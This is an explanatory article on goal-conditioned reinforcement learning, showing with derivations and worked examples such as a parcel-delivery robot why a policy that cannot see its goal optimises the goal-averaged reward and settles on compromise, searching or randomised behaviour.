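# Why a reinforcement-learning policy that cannot see its goal settles on a compromise, and when goal conditioning avoids it

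## What it means for a policy to know its goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. A policy can specialise when there is one task with one way of scoring it, but many systems have to serve several goals. A warehouse robot gets a new destination with every load, and a music recommender picks songs for people whose tastes have little in common. If the policy does not receive the current goal as an input, training still rewards it according to that goal, but it cannot act differently when the goal changes. It then often settles on behaviour that is tolerable for many goals and best for few. The usual remedy is goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which the policy takes the goal as an input alongside its observations of the world.

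### The Markov decision process

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it by five components. The state s describes the situation at one time step, and the action a is what the agent (the learner that makes the decisions) does in that state. The transition probability p(s'|s,a) is the chance that the environment then moves to state s'. The reward r(s,a) is a single number that scores the step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count: a reward k steps away counts γ^k times as much as the same reward now.

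Adding up the discounted rewards from time t onwards gives the return:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The value function V(s) is the expected return from starting in state s and following the policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

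*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) uses a small example to show the difference between reward and value. An agent is in one of two places, A or B, and can move or stay. Staying in B gives a reward of 1 at every step, because there is food there, and everything else gives 0. Moving from A succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in A. Take γ = 0.9 and a policy that goes to B and stays. B then has a value of 10, by the sum above. The value of A satisfies V(A) = 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V(A)), which gives about 8.8. The agent never gets a reward in A, but A's value is almost as high as B's because the policy goes from A to B.

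The Markov assumption is that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that, under this assumption, a finite MDP with discounting always has an optimal policy that achieves the highest possible value from every state at once, without memory or randomness. But this guarantee applies to a single reward function. When a hidden goal determines the reward, the same action in the same state can earn different rewards in different episodes.

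### Many goals, one policy

To bring in goals, we replace the single reward function with a family of them, r_g(s,a), one for each goal g. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2018) does this for a simulated four-legged robot, where each goal is a position on the floor. The robot earns 1 when it comes within a set distance of that position, which ends the episode, and 0 until then. With this reward, the expected return for a goal is the probability of reaching it in the time allowed.

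Here, a "goal" means whatever selects the reward function for an episode. This follows the broad usage in the lecture slides of Stanford's *Multi-Task and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, where an index number, a description in words or a state to reach can identify a task, and reaching a state is only a special case. Some papers use the word more narrowly. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025), for instance, treats a goal as an intended outcome of the agent's behaviour, as opposed to a label that someone attaches to the task. The broad sense is more useful for deciding what a policy needs as input. It also includes a person's preferences, since they too determine which behaviour scores well.

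The environment usually draws a goal g from a distribution p(g) at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends, as in *PPAAS* (2025), which applies goal-conditioned learning to analogue circuit design. As Charlesworth and Montana (2020) point out in *PlanGAN*, the goal affects what the agent does but not how the environment responds. Stanford's broader multi-task setting also lets tasks differ in their dynamics, or even in which actions exist. A policy in that setting may lack information about its own body or surroundings as well as its goal, and it would be hard to tell which gap was reducing its reward.

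Two kinds of policy can face this problem:

- A **goal-agnostic policy**, π(a|s), chooses its action from the state alone. Its input contains neither the goal nor the past rewards.
- A **goal-conditioned policy**, π(a|s,g), chooses its action from the state and the goal together.

The definition excludes past rewards because they reveal information about the goal. An agent that remembers earning nothing at one spot on the floor has learned something about where it should be. The state can also reveal the goal. If a robot's camera image includes the address label on the parcel, then s already contains g, and a policy that looks goal-agnostic on paper may not be. Conversely, a policy can have g among its inputs but learn to ignore it during training. By definition, then, a policy "knows the goal" if that information is available to it, whether or not the policy uses it.

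For both kinds of policy, the training procedure uses rewards that depend on g in every episode. The policies differ in whether g is available when they choose an action.

### The same score for both

Designers normally judge both kinds of policy by the same number, the expected return over the goal distribution:

J(π) = Σ_g p(g) · E[ r_g(s_0,a_0) + γ r_g(s_1,a_1) + γ² r_g(s_2,a_2) + … ]

The expectation E averages over starting states, the policy's choices and the environment's transitions. The outer sum averages over goals, each weighted by how often it comes up. Charlesworth and Montana state this as the aim of goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. Florensa and colleagues use the version without discounting. With their reward, it equals the average probability of success across goals, which they call coverage. The same formula applies whether or not the policy sees g. The only difference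 is that a goal-agnostic policy draws its actions from π(a|s) and a goal-conditioned one from π(a|s,g).

Any goal-agnostic policy is also a goal-conditioned policy that gives the same action probabilities for every g. The best goal-conditioned policy therefore cannot score lower than the best goal-agnostic one, but training may not find it. One policy for a wide range of goals needs considerably more data than a policy for a single goal, as *PPAAS* acknowledges. A badly trained goal-conditioned policy can easily do worse than a well-trained goal-agnostic one.

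The weights p(g) also affect which policies count as good. Florensa and colleagues assume for simplicity that every goal is equally likely, but any distribution works. With success-or-failure rewards, a goal that comes up in one episode out of a hundred can change J by at most 0.01, so a policy can fail that goal completely and still have an excellent score.

If we treat the pair (s,g) as the state, the goal-agnostic policy is missing part of it. Transitions change s as before and leave g fixed. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), a paper on training robots, uses this construction. It gives an ordinary MDP with a single reward function, so the standard algorithms apply unchanged, and in the finite case an optimal policy is guaranteed to exist. Since that policy is best from every pair (s,g), it is best for every goal. Value functions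 can also take the goal as an input, which gives the universal value function approximator (UVFA).

A goal-agnostic policy in this enlarged problem sees s but not g, so the problem is partially observable. Santana notes that the usual algorithms still run when the agent receives an incomplete observation, but that performance may suffer from the missing information. Much the same happens when a designer leaves out the goal. The code runs without errors, and the reward rises during training because the policy can still improve its average reward over goals. The training curve therefore may not reveal that an input is missing.

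### A parcel for one of two flats

Suppose a delivery robot stands at the entrance of a building with a parcel for either the west flat or the east flat. It can leave the parcel at either flat or in the lobby. Any of these ends the episode, so the robot makes only one decision and discounting doesn't matter. Leaving the parcel at the right flat earns a reward of 1, and leaving it at the wrong flat earns 0. Leaving it in the lobby earns 0.6 whichever flat it was meant for, because the resident will get the parcel but has to come down for it.

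| Where the robot leaves the parcel | Reward if the address is west | Reward if the address is east |
|---|---|---|
| West flat | 1 | 0 |
| East flat | 0 | 1 |
| Lobby | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Here the goal g is the address, and each column of the table is one reward function r_g. The state is always the same robot, parcel and entrance. A robot that receives the address as an input reads the column for that address and picks the flat that gives a reward of 1, so it never has a reason to use the lobby.

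If the robot isn't told the address, it still receives the reward in the table after each delivery, and training still adjusts the policy to those rewards. But it must choose a row without knowing which column applies, so its choice (or its odds, if it randomises) must be the same on west days and east days. The best row in each column is a flat that scores zero in the other, and the lobby is best in neither. The best choice overall therefore depends on how often each address comes up and on the lobby's reward of 0.6.

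### Learning from reward and learning from demonstrations

The robot above learns where a parcel should go by trying actions and receiving rewards, without being shown. Imitation learning instead starts from demonstrations, which are records of what an expert did in each state. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict the recorded actions by making them as probable as possible, usually by minimising the sum of −log π(a|s) over the records. It needs no reward function, so it suits behaviour that people can perform but would struggle to score. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

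A policy cloned from an expert is generally not meant to outperform that expert, according to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025). Gammelli and colleagues explain that small errors also accumulate, because one slightly wrong action takes the agent to a state the expert seldom visited, where its next action is likely to be worse. A policy that closely matches the recorded actions can therefore still fail when it runs.

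In both approaches, the designer has to decide whether to give the policy its goal as an input. Gammelli and colleagues allow each recorded demonstration to include a context, such as a description of the task, which the designer can give to the policy or leave out. Stanford's slides describe a robot that learns from demonstrations to flatten a towel and to hang one up, with the instruction as an input. The two approaches overlap in methods that train on recorded behaviour, as cloning does, but condition the policy on a goal or a desired level of reward. This conditioning lets them learn from demonstrations that were far from perfect.

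Even so, hiding the goal can affect a cloned policy and a reward-trained policy differently. Suppose the delivery robot is cloned from the records of human couriers who could read the address and took every parcel to a flat, so the lobby never appears as a destination. If the addresses are removed from those records, the robot sees the same entrance followed sometimes by "west" and sometimes by "east", and training pushes it to reproduce the two actions in those proportions. A robot that learns from reward will sooner or later try the lobby while exploring, and will earn 0.6 for it.

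## Working out what a policy without the goal is trained to do

Whether the reward-trained robot keeps using the lobby depends on how 0.6 compares with the reward from the flats over many parcels. More generally, under a few conditions, a goal-agnostic policy faces an ordinary MDP whose reward is the average of the goals' rewards. The proof uses marginalisation, which means summing over a variable the policy does not observe, here the goal, and weighting each value by its probability.

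### Averaging the rewards

Write V_g(π) for the expected return of policy π when the goal is g. The score from the previous section is then

J(π) = Σ_g p(g) · V_g(π)

An episode produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1 and so on. To get its probability under a goal-agnostic policy, we multiply the chance of the starting state by the chance of each action and each transition:

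P(τ|π) = p(s_0) · π(a_0|s_0) · p(s_1|s_0,a_0) · π(a_1|s_1) · …

The goal appears nowhere in this product. The policy doesn't receive it, and the environment responds to an action in the same way whatever the goal is. The robot therefore produces the same trajectories, with the same probabilities, on west days and on east days. Only the rewards differ:

V_g(π) = Σ_τ P(τ|π) · [ r_g(s_0,a_0) + γ r_g(s_1,a_1) + … ]

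Now put this into J and do the sum over goals first:

J(π) = Σ_τ P(τ|π) · [ Σ_g p(g) r_g(s_0,a_0) + γ Σ_g p(g) r_g(s_1,a_1) + … ]

Each inner sum is the averaged reward, r̄(s,a) = Σ_g p(g) r_g(s,a), so

J(π) = E[ r̄(s_0,a_0) + γ r̄(s_1,a_1) + … ]

This is the expected return in an ordinary MDP with the original states, actions and transitions, and reward r̄. The derivation is exact and holds for every goal-agnostic policy. It fails for a goal-conditioned policy because the action probabilities π(a|s,g) depend on the goal. The distribution of trajectories therefore changes with g, and the sum over goals cannot be moved inside the expectation over trajectories.

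During training, the hidden goal looks like noise in the reward. The same delivery earns 1 on some days and 0 on others, and without the goal as an input, the policy can only be trained to maximize the average reward, r̄. As in any finite MDP, the best policy for r̄ can be deterministic and memoryless, but r̄ may not be the reward function of any actual goal.

When the delivery robot's two addresses are equally likely, the west flat has an average reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The east flat also averages 0.5, and the lobby averages 0.6. If the robot goes to the lobby with probability q, its average reward is 0.5 + 0.1q, however it divides the other deliveries between the flats. This is highest at q = 1, so the robot should always use the lobby, even though that isn't the best place for either address. Other odds and rewards lead to different compromises.

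### Where the goals' gradients cancel

Many algorithms train a policy by policy gradient. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, and the gradient ∇J lists how fast the score rises as each parameter increases. Training repeatedly takes a small step in that direction. Since J is a weighted sum, so is its gradient:

∇J = Σ_g p(g) · ∇V_g

A common way to set up the policy is the softmax, which gives each action a in state s a parameter θ(s,a) and makes π(a|s) proportional to exp(θ(s,a)). Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give the slope for each parameter as

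∂V/∂θ(s,a) = d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s,a) / (1 − γ)

Here d(s) is the discounted share of time the policy spends in s. The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) measures how much better action a is than the policy's usual behaviour in s. For the delivery robot, which makes a single decision, the slope reduces to π(a) times the difference between the action's reward and the policy's average reward.

Suppose the robot starts by choosing each of its three options a third of the time. It then averages 0.533 for either address, and the slopes are:

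| Parameter for | Slope from west parcels | Slope from east parcels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| West flat | +0.156 | −0.178 | −0.011 |
| East flat | −0.178 | +0.156 | −0.011 |
| Lobby | +0.022 | +0.022 | +0.022 |

West parcels push the policy strongly towards the west flat and east parcels push it slightly harder away from that flat, so the two pushes nearly cancel when averaged. The only effect common to both goals is a weak push towards the lobby, so training moves the policy in that direction.

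When the robot's choice is continuous, the gradients from the two goals can cancel exactly. Suppose the robot can leave the parcel anywhere along a corridor, at a position x between 0 (the west door) and 1 (the east door), and the reward is 1 minus the squared distance to the correct door. The slope of the reward is −2x for west parcels and 2(1 − x) for east parcels. At x = 0.5 these slopes are −1 and +1, so their average is zero and training stops, although either goal on its own would keep moving x. In practice, an algorithm estimates the gradient from a limited batch of episodes. A batch with more west parcels than east ones still moves x slightly west, so the position jitters around 0.5 unless the steps shrink.

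The three-way choice ends slightly differently, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Once the robot always uses the lobby, shifting a little probability to the west flat would gain 0.4 per unit on west parcels and lose 0.6 per unit on east ones. That is an average loss of 0.1 per unit, so training leaves the policy at the lobby. With a softmax, each goal's slope also shrinks towards zero as the policy nears certainty, because the slope for an action contains the probability of choosing it. A small gradient for one goal therefore doesn't prove that the policy serves that goal well.

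### Whether training reaches the best compromise

The derivation gives the best goal-agnostic policy, but training might not find it. J is not concave in the parameters, so a gradient method could in principle stop at a point that is only locally best. Agarwal and colleagues studied the tabular case, where each state-action pair has its own softmax parameter. They proved that gradient ascent approaches the optimal value from every state if it uses exact gradients, if every state has some chance of being the starting state, and if the step size is at most (1 − γ)³/8 for rewards between 0 and 1. They left open whether the result holds when some states are never starting states.

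Their theorem guarantees only eventual convergence. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that the shortfall in value after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/t. But Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, cite a lower bound in which the constant multiplying 1/t grows exponentially with the number of states and the length of the horizon.

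These guarantees apply to a hidden goal only because of the marginalisation argument. If we treat the pair (s,g) as the state, a goal-agnostic policy is restricted to acting identically in all pairs that share the same s, and policy gradient has no general guarantee for restricted policies. In the averaged MDP, however, the state is s, and a table with an entry for every state and action can represent any policy. Hiding the goal therefore adds no suboptimal stopping points, as long as the averaging is valid.

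Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example in which restricting the policy leads gradient descent to a bad solution. An agent moves between a left and a right state. Staying on the left costs 1 per step, staying on the right costs nothing, and switching costs 2. The policy must choose "right" with the same probability θ in both states. When the discount factor exceeds 1/2, the optimal policy is to always choose "right", which the restriction allows. Yet gradient descent from a small θ converges to θ = 0, where the agent stays on the left for good.

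*Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) works through the same example with γ = 0.8 and a 60% chance of starting on the left. Any initial θ below about 0.32 leads to the wrong end, where the expected discounted cost is 5.4 instead of 1.2. The paper attributes this failure to the gradient measuring the effect of choosing "right" once and then returning to the old policy. A single trip to the right incurs the switching cost twice and gains almost nothing. The benefit comes from staying there, but when θ is tiny, a trajectory with two or more "right" moves has a probability of order θ² or less, so it drops out of the derivative. The paper proposes sampling a deterministic policy and keeping it for k steps before sampling again, so that the gradient can include the benefit of staying.

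A neural network is also a restricted policy, because it shares parameters between states, so a change that helps in one state can hurt in another. Bhandari and Russo rule out bad stopping points if, among other things, the class is closed under policy improvement, meaning that switching any policy in the class to the action that looks best in each state gives another policy in the class. Few designers could check this for a large network. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) reports that even much simpler policies, which apply a softmax to a weighted sum of features, can have exponentially many suboptimal local maxima for some features and rewards. Chen and colleagues prove fast convergence for policies of this type, but they assume that the gradients are exact and that the features can represent the action values exactly, up to a constant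 for each state.

Training can also stall where the reward is hard to reach. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a chain of H + 2 states in which only the far end gives a reward and the agent chooses the correct action less than a quarter of the time. For H = 600, the gradient is below 10^−71 by their bound, although the policy's return is at least 75 below the optimum. A flat training curve can therefore mean either that the policy has reached the best compromise or that it has hardly found any reward.

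Many implementations also add a bonus for randomness, or entropy, which changes which policy is optimal. With a bonus of strength τ, the optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), where Q includes the bonus from later steps. With τ = 0.1, the delivery robot goes to the lobby 58% of the time and to each flat 21% of the time. Its visits to the flats are unrelated to where the parcels should go, though someone watching might think it had partly worked out the addresses.

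### When rewards are weighted sums of features

Designers often describe a reward as a weighted sum of features. The features φ(s,a) record things like travel time or noise, and the weights w_g state how much each one matters for goal g, so that r_g(s,a) = φ(s,a)·w_g. The averaged reward is then

r̄(s,a) = Σ_g p(g) φ(s,a)·w_g = φ(s,a)·w̄, where w̄ = Σ_g p(g) w_g

Training therefore optimises the policy for the mean of the weights. Suppose half of a music service's listeners give fast songs a weight of +1 and the other half give them −1, while everyone gives familiar songs +0.1. The mean weight is 0 for speed and 0.1 for familiarity. A recommender that cannot tell listeners apart will learn to play familiar songs. Speed has no effect on its average reward, even though it matters ten times as much as familiarity to every listener.

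How widely the weights vary does not affect which goal-agnostic policy is best. If everybody were indifferent to speed, w̄ would be the same and so would the optimal recommender, but it would then suit everyone.

Optimising for the mean weights also differs from averaging the best policies for each goal. We can put the delivery robot in the linear form by using one feature for each destination, with weights (1, 0, 0.6) for west parcels and (0, 1, 0.6) for east ones. The mean is (0.5, 0.5, 0.6), so the best policy goes to the lobby and scores 0.6. Averaging the two best policies would send the robot to each flat half the time, for a score of 0.5.

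### When the observation hints at the goal

The derivation assumed that the starting state and everything after it are independent of the goal. Suppose instead that the depot puts a blue sticker on 80% of west parcels and on 20% of east ones, and that the robot can see it. With equal odds to begin with, a blue sticker makes west 80% likely by Bayes' rule. In a one-step problem like this one, the fixed weights p(g) give way to posterior probabilities, the odds after seeing the state:

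r̄(s,a) = Σ_g p(g|s) r_g(s,a)

Taking a blue-stickered parcel to the west flat now earns 0.8 on average, as does taking an unstickered one to the east flat. Both earn more than going to the lobby, so the robot has become partly goal-conditioned even though no one added an input.

The same formula covers longer episodes if the sticker stays in view and the goal affects nothing else that the robot sees. The policy then faces a separate averaged MDP for each kind of sticker. The formula can fail when the hint disappears. Suppose west parcels enter the grounds by a west gate and east parcels by an east gate, and the robot sees only its current location. If the policy takes parcels from the west gate straight to the west flat and only those from the east gate through a courtyard, a robot in the courtyard must be carrying an east parcel. If the policy takes both through the courtyard, a parcel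 there is equally likely to be either kind, and the lobby is the best destination. The right average for the courtyard depends on what the policy does at the gates, so no fixed r̄ describes the problem.

Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, derive the gradient for a wider family of problems that includes this one. In the notation used here, the slope for choosing action a in state s at time t is

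∂J/∂π_t(a|s) = Σ_g b_{t,g}(s) · Q_{t,g}(s,a)

where b_{t,g}(s) is the joint probability that the goal is g and that the policy is in state s at time t. Dividing these weights by their sum gives the posterior p(g|s) at that time under the current policy. If the starting state and transitions are the same for every goal, b_{t,g}(s) is just p(g) times the probability of being in s, and the fixed weights return. Otherwise the weights shift as the policy changes. The best policy may then require simultaneous changes in two or more states, none of which would help alone.

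### When the goal changes what happens next

The derivation also assumes that the transitions, including the end of the episode, do not depend on the goal. Many goal-reaching tasks violate this assumption. In Florensa and colleagues' four-legged robot task, for example, the episode ends when the robot reaches the target.

Suppose the delivery robot must knock at doors until the right resident answers, which earns 1 and ends the episode. After a failed knock, the hallway looks exactly as before. If we average the transitions as well as the rewards, every knock has a new 50% chance of success, so a robot that always knocks at the west door should succeed within ten knocks 99.9% of the time. In reality it succeeds half the time, because on east days nobody at that door will ever take the parcel. A robot that picks a door at random for each knock does reach 99.9%. In the averaged model, the two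 policies perform equally well and randomness is never necessary, but in the real problem a policy that sees only the hallway needs randomness to succeed more than half the time.

A **multi-model MDP** describes such problems correctly. It is a weighted set of MDPs that share states and actions but have their own transitions and rewards. The task is to find a single policy, based on the current state and time step, that maximizes the weighted average return. *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, by Steimle, Kaufman and Denton, applies the idea to blood pressure and cholesterol treatment, where published models of cardiovascular risk disagree. The hidden variable there is which model is right, and it has the same mathematical role as a hidden goal.

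Finding the best policy of this kind is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked on every instance would also give fast methods for a large family of hard problems. Su and Petrik conclude that policy gradient, which reaches the optimum in an ordinary tabular MDP, cannot be expected to do so here. The hardness result concerns the worst case, and integer programming can solve small instances exactly.

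Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) note in *RL for Latent MDPs* that with M equally likely models, the best memoryless policy earns at least 1/M of what the best policy with memory earns. When rewards are never negative, the best policy for the model with the highest achievable return is enough to reach this bound. It earns that return whenever its model comes up, which is 1/M of the time, and no policy can average more than that return across the models. The bound is half for two goals but only 1% for a hundred.

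Steimle et al. (2021), in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, report that averaging can still be nearly optimal when the models are similar, and that the benefit of solving the real problem tends to grow as the models' parameters spread out. Su and Petrik's experiments show both outcomes. They compared the averaged model with natural gradient descent, a form of policy gradient, and with their own algorithm, CADP, which repeatedly recomputes the weights b under the current policy and uses them to improve the policy. The last column gives the return of a policy that knows which model applies. Each figure is a mean over test models, and higher is better.

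| Problem | Averaged model | Natural gradient | CADP | Told the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River swimming | 201 | 203 | 204 | 210 |
| Pest control | −704 | −542 | −361 | −168 |
| Pest control, fewer models | −2147 | −1915 | −1067 | −882 |
| Inventory | 323 | 323 | 323 | 332 |
| HIV treatment (thousands) | 42 | 42 | 42 | 53 |

In three of the five problems, the averaged model does about as well as any policy can without information about the true model. In pest control, it loses roughly twice as much as CADP. The gradient method also performs well below CADP on that problem, so a designer who trained by gradient alone could blame the missing information for a loss that better optimisation would partly recover. CADP isn't guaranteed to find the best policy either, because it stops when changing the action in any single state brings no improvement.

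### When the policy remembers its rewards

The last condition concerns what the policy remembers. If the goal g affects only the rewards, the policy can't learn anything about g from past states and actions, so the best policy is still the one that maximizes the reward averaged over goals. But if the policy remembers past rewards, its later actions depend on g through those rewards, and so does the probability of a trajectory.

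Suppose the delivery robot has two parcels per episode, both for the same address. Without memory, its best plan is to deliver both to the lobby, for a total reward of 1.2. With memory, it can try the west flat first, then go back there if that earned a reward or switch to the other flat if it didn't. The first parcel earns 0.5 on average and the second always earns 1, so the total averages 1.5.

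Now suppose the address changes at random between the two parcels. The averaged reward r̄ is the same as before, but the first result no longer helps predict the second, and the best total with memory falls back to 1.2. Two problems with the same r̄ can therefore have different best policies when the policy remembers rewards, because r̄ omits how rewards vary together within an episode. *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs* (Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about problems with shared transitions and a hidden reward function. For two equally likely reward functions, the paper's algorithm estimates the correlations between pairs of rewards, and the number of episodes it needs grows with the square of the number of state-action pairs.

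## Predicting which compromise the policy settles on

When the two addresses are equally likely, the delivery robot leaves every parcel in the lobby. With other odds, or a different reward for the lobby, the same training would send it to one flat every time. In tasks that allow more than one attempt, the best goal-agnostic policy may search for the goal or choose actions at random. Each of these policies maximises the average score over goals, but they differ greatly in how well they do on each goal.

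### Settling in the middle or picking a side

Let p be the share of parcels for the west flat and c the reward for using the lobby. The average reward is p for the west flat, 1 − p for the east flat and c for the lobby, so the best average is max(p, 1 − p, c). At c = 0.6, the robot uses the lobby only when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. Outside that range, it always delivers to the flat that gets more parcels. At c = 0.4, it never uses the lobby, because one of the flats always averages at least 0.5.

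| Share of west parcels | Lobby's reward | Best choice | West parcels earn | East parcels earn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.6 | Lobby | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.59 | 0.6 | Lobby | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.61 | 0.6 | West flat | 1 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 0.61 | 0.4 | West flat | 1 | 0 | 0.61 |

Between the second and third rows, the average rises by 0.01, but the residents of the east flat go from tolerable service to none. A small change in the mix of training episodes is enough to cause this, and a designer who watches only the average would miss it.

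More goals favour the middle option. In a building with N equally likely flats, each flat earns an average reward of 1/N, so the policy chooses the lobby whenever the lobby's reward, c, is above 1/N. With ten flats, a lobby reward of 0.11 is enough, even though the correct flat would earn 1.

If the robot can stop anywhere between the doors, its best position also depends on the shape of the reward. In the corridor from the previous section, with the west door at 0 and the east door at 1, the squared-distance reward makes x = 1 − p the best position, which shifts smoothly as the odds change. If the robot loses the plain distance instead, the average reward is p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x. This is a straight line in x, so the best position is at the likelier door unless the odds are exactly equal. A reward that is 1 within a tenth of the corridor's length from the correct door, and 0 elsewhere, also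 makes the robot pick a door. Roughly, a policy settles in the middle when small misses lose little reward and large ones lose a lot.

The compromise depends on the size of the rewards as well as the odds, because the average weights each reward by its probability. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that cannot tell which of several MDPs they face because their training covered too few cases. The mathematics is the same as for a hidden goal. In one of the paper's examples, an action earns 1 in a common MDP and loses a large amount L in a rare one that occurs with probability ε. Always taking the action is optimal with probability 1 − ε, yet its average reward is negative once L exceeds 1/ε − 1. If the rare MDP occurs one time in a hundred, any loss above 99 makes the average negative. Acting at random then scores better, because it takes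 the action only half the time, and never taking the action scores better still.

In another of their examples, two actions each give a reward of 1 under one goal and −2 under the other, while staying put gives 0. If the goals are equally likely, both actions average −0.5, so the best memoryless policy always stays put, which is optimal for neither goal. The lobby is the same kind of option. Voting among the best policies for each goal, or averaging them, cannot find such an option because none of those policies ever uses it.

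Ghosh and colleagues therefore propose LEEP, an algorithm that trains several policies jointly. Each policy learns from its own sample of the training cases and is penalized for disagreeing with the combined policy. They prove that, with a large enough penalty, solving this joint problem gives the best single policy for the sampled MDPs. They trained LEEP on 200 randomly generated levels from each of four video games. On new levels, it beat PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, in three games and matched it in the fourth.

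The policy has no compromise to settle on when the goals are exact opposites. If r_east = −r_west, the averaged reward is (2p − 1) · r_west. At equal odds this is zero for every state and action, so all goal-agnostic policies score the same and the exact gradient is zero. In practice the policy drifts with the sampling noise in its batches, or moves towards uniform randomness if the algorithm includes an entropy bonus. At p = 0.51, the averaged reward is 0.02 times the west reward. The best goal-agnostic policy is then the best possible one for west and the worst possible one for east, though training may take a long time to find it because the signal is so weak.

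### Searching for the goal

Many tasks let an agent try one place and then another within the same episode. A policy that cannot see its goal can then reach every goal, but it reaches some of them late.

In a simple example, a robot starts in cell 0 of a line of cells numbered −3 to +3, and a reward of 1 is equally likely to be at either end. Reaching the reward ends the episode, and a reward that takes k steps to reach counts for 0.9^k. If the policy receives the goal as an input, the robot walks straight there and earns 0.9³ = 0.729. If the policy runs without the goal but with a memory of where the robot has been, the robot can walk to one end and, if the episode continues, turn round and walk six steps to the other. It then earns 0.729 half the time and 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.387 the other half, which averages about 0.558.

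A memoryless policy cannot make this trip reliably. In cell −2 the robot must step left on the way out and right on the way back, but both visits look the same to it. If it always walks to the same end, it averages about 0.365. If it steps left or right at random, it eventually reaches both ends, but so slowly that it averages only about 0.26. An open floor can be easier than a line because the robot can take a route that passes through each place only once, so its position is enough to determine its next step.

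Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, prove a general version. Their agent moves a fixed distance per step, and the goal is a circle in an unknown position. Entering the circle earns 1 and ends the episode. They measure a policy by its **optimality ratio**, which is its average value over the goals divided by the average value of the best policy for each goal. Suppose there are N equally likely goals, all equally far from the start, and going from any one to any other takes at least d steps. A deterministic policy without the goal then has

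ratio ≤ (1/N) · (1 − γ^{Nd}) / (1 − γ^d)

The right-hand side averages the discounts caused by delay. The policy can reach one goal on time, another d steps late, another 2d steps late and so on, so the average over N goals is (1 + γ^d + γ^{2d} + … + γ^{(N−1)d})/N. On the line, N = 2 and d = 6, so the bound is 0.766. The policy with memory achieves exactly this ratio (0.558/0.729).

As the goals move further apart, the bound falls toward 1/N, because the reward for reaching any goal after the first is discounted to almost nothing. The bound falls more slowly when the discount factor γ is higher. For ten goals 20 steps apart, it is 0.11 at γ = 0.9 and 0.48 at γ = 0.99. A search may therefore be acceptable to a designer who cares little about delay but not to one who cares more.

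A goal-agnostic policy does much better when the goals overlap. If every goal circle contains the centres of all the others, the policy can head for a point inside all of them. When crossing a circle's radius takes τ steps, the policy arrives at most τ steps late, so its ratio is at least about γ^τ, however many goals there are. With τ = 2 and γ = 0.9, γ^τ is 0.81. Both results concern specially arranged goals, and a real task may fall anywhere between them.

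Beukman and colleagues also ran experiments in which the hidden variable changes how the environment responds instead of where the reward is. (For the circle problem, they show that these two cases are equivalent after a change of coordinates.) In one task, the agent has to hold a number near zero, and a hidden multiplier sets how far and in which direction its actions move the number. When they trained policies on the multipliers 1 and 5 and tested them on values from 0 to 10, the policy that could not see the multiplier did only slightly worse than one that received it as an extra input. When they trained on −5, −1, 1 and 5 and tested from −10 to 10, the policy that could not see the multiplier failed completely, because any action that moves the number toward zero with a positive multiplier moves it away from zero with a negative one.

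A compromise can also slow training. On a task of balancing poles of different lengths, the policy that didn't receive the pole's length eventually did about as well as the others. But it needed more than 600,000 steps to pass an average reward of 400, while most of the policies that received the length needed fewer than 100,000.

### Repeated attempts without memory

Some agents attempt the same goal repeatedly with no memory of their earlier attempts. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, give the example of a cookie hidden in one of two jars. The agent opens one jar per attempt, and the cookie stays in the same jar throughout.

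If the policy opens the right jar with probability π, it needs 1/π attempts on average. Let p(a) be the probability that the cookie is in jar a, and π(a) the probability of opening that jar. The expected number of attempts is then

Σ_a p(a) / π(a)

To minimise this while keeping the probabilities π(a) summing to 1, we add a term λ(Σ_a π(a) − 1) and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero. This gives p(a)/π(a)² = λ for every jar, so π(a) must be proportional to √p(a). The best policy is random, and it tries unlikely jars with a probability higher than p(a).

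Suppose the cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and in the right jar with probability 0.2. The square roots of these probabilities are in the ratio 2 to 1, so the policy should open the left jar two thirds of the time.

| Policy | Chance of opening the left jar | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the cookie's location | 1 or 0, as appropriate | 1 |
| Remembers its failed attempts | 1 at first, then 0 | 1.2 |
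| Square-root rule | 2/3 | 1.8 |
| Matches the odds | 0.8 | 2 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 2 |
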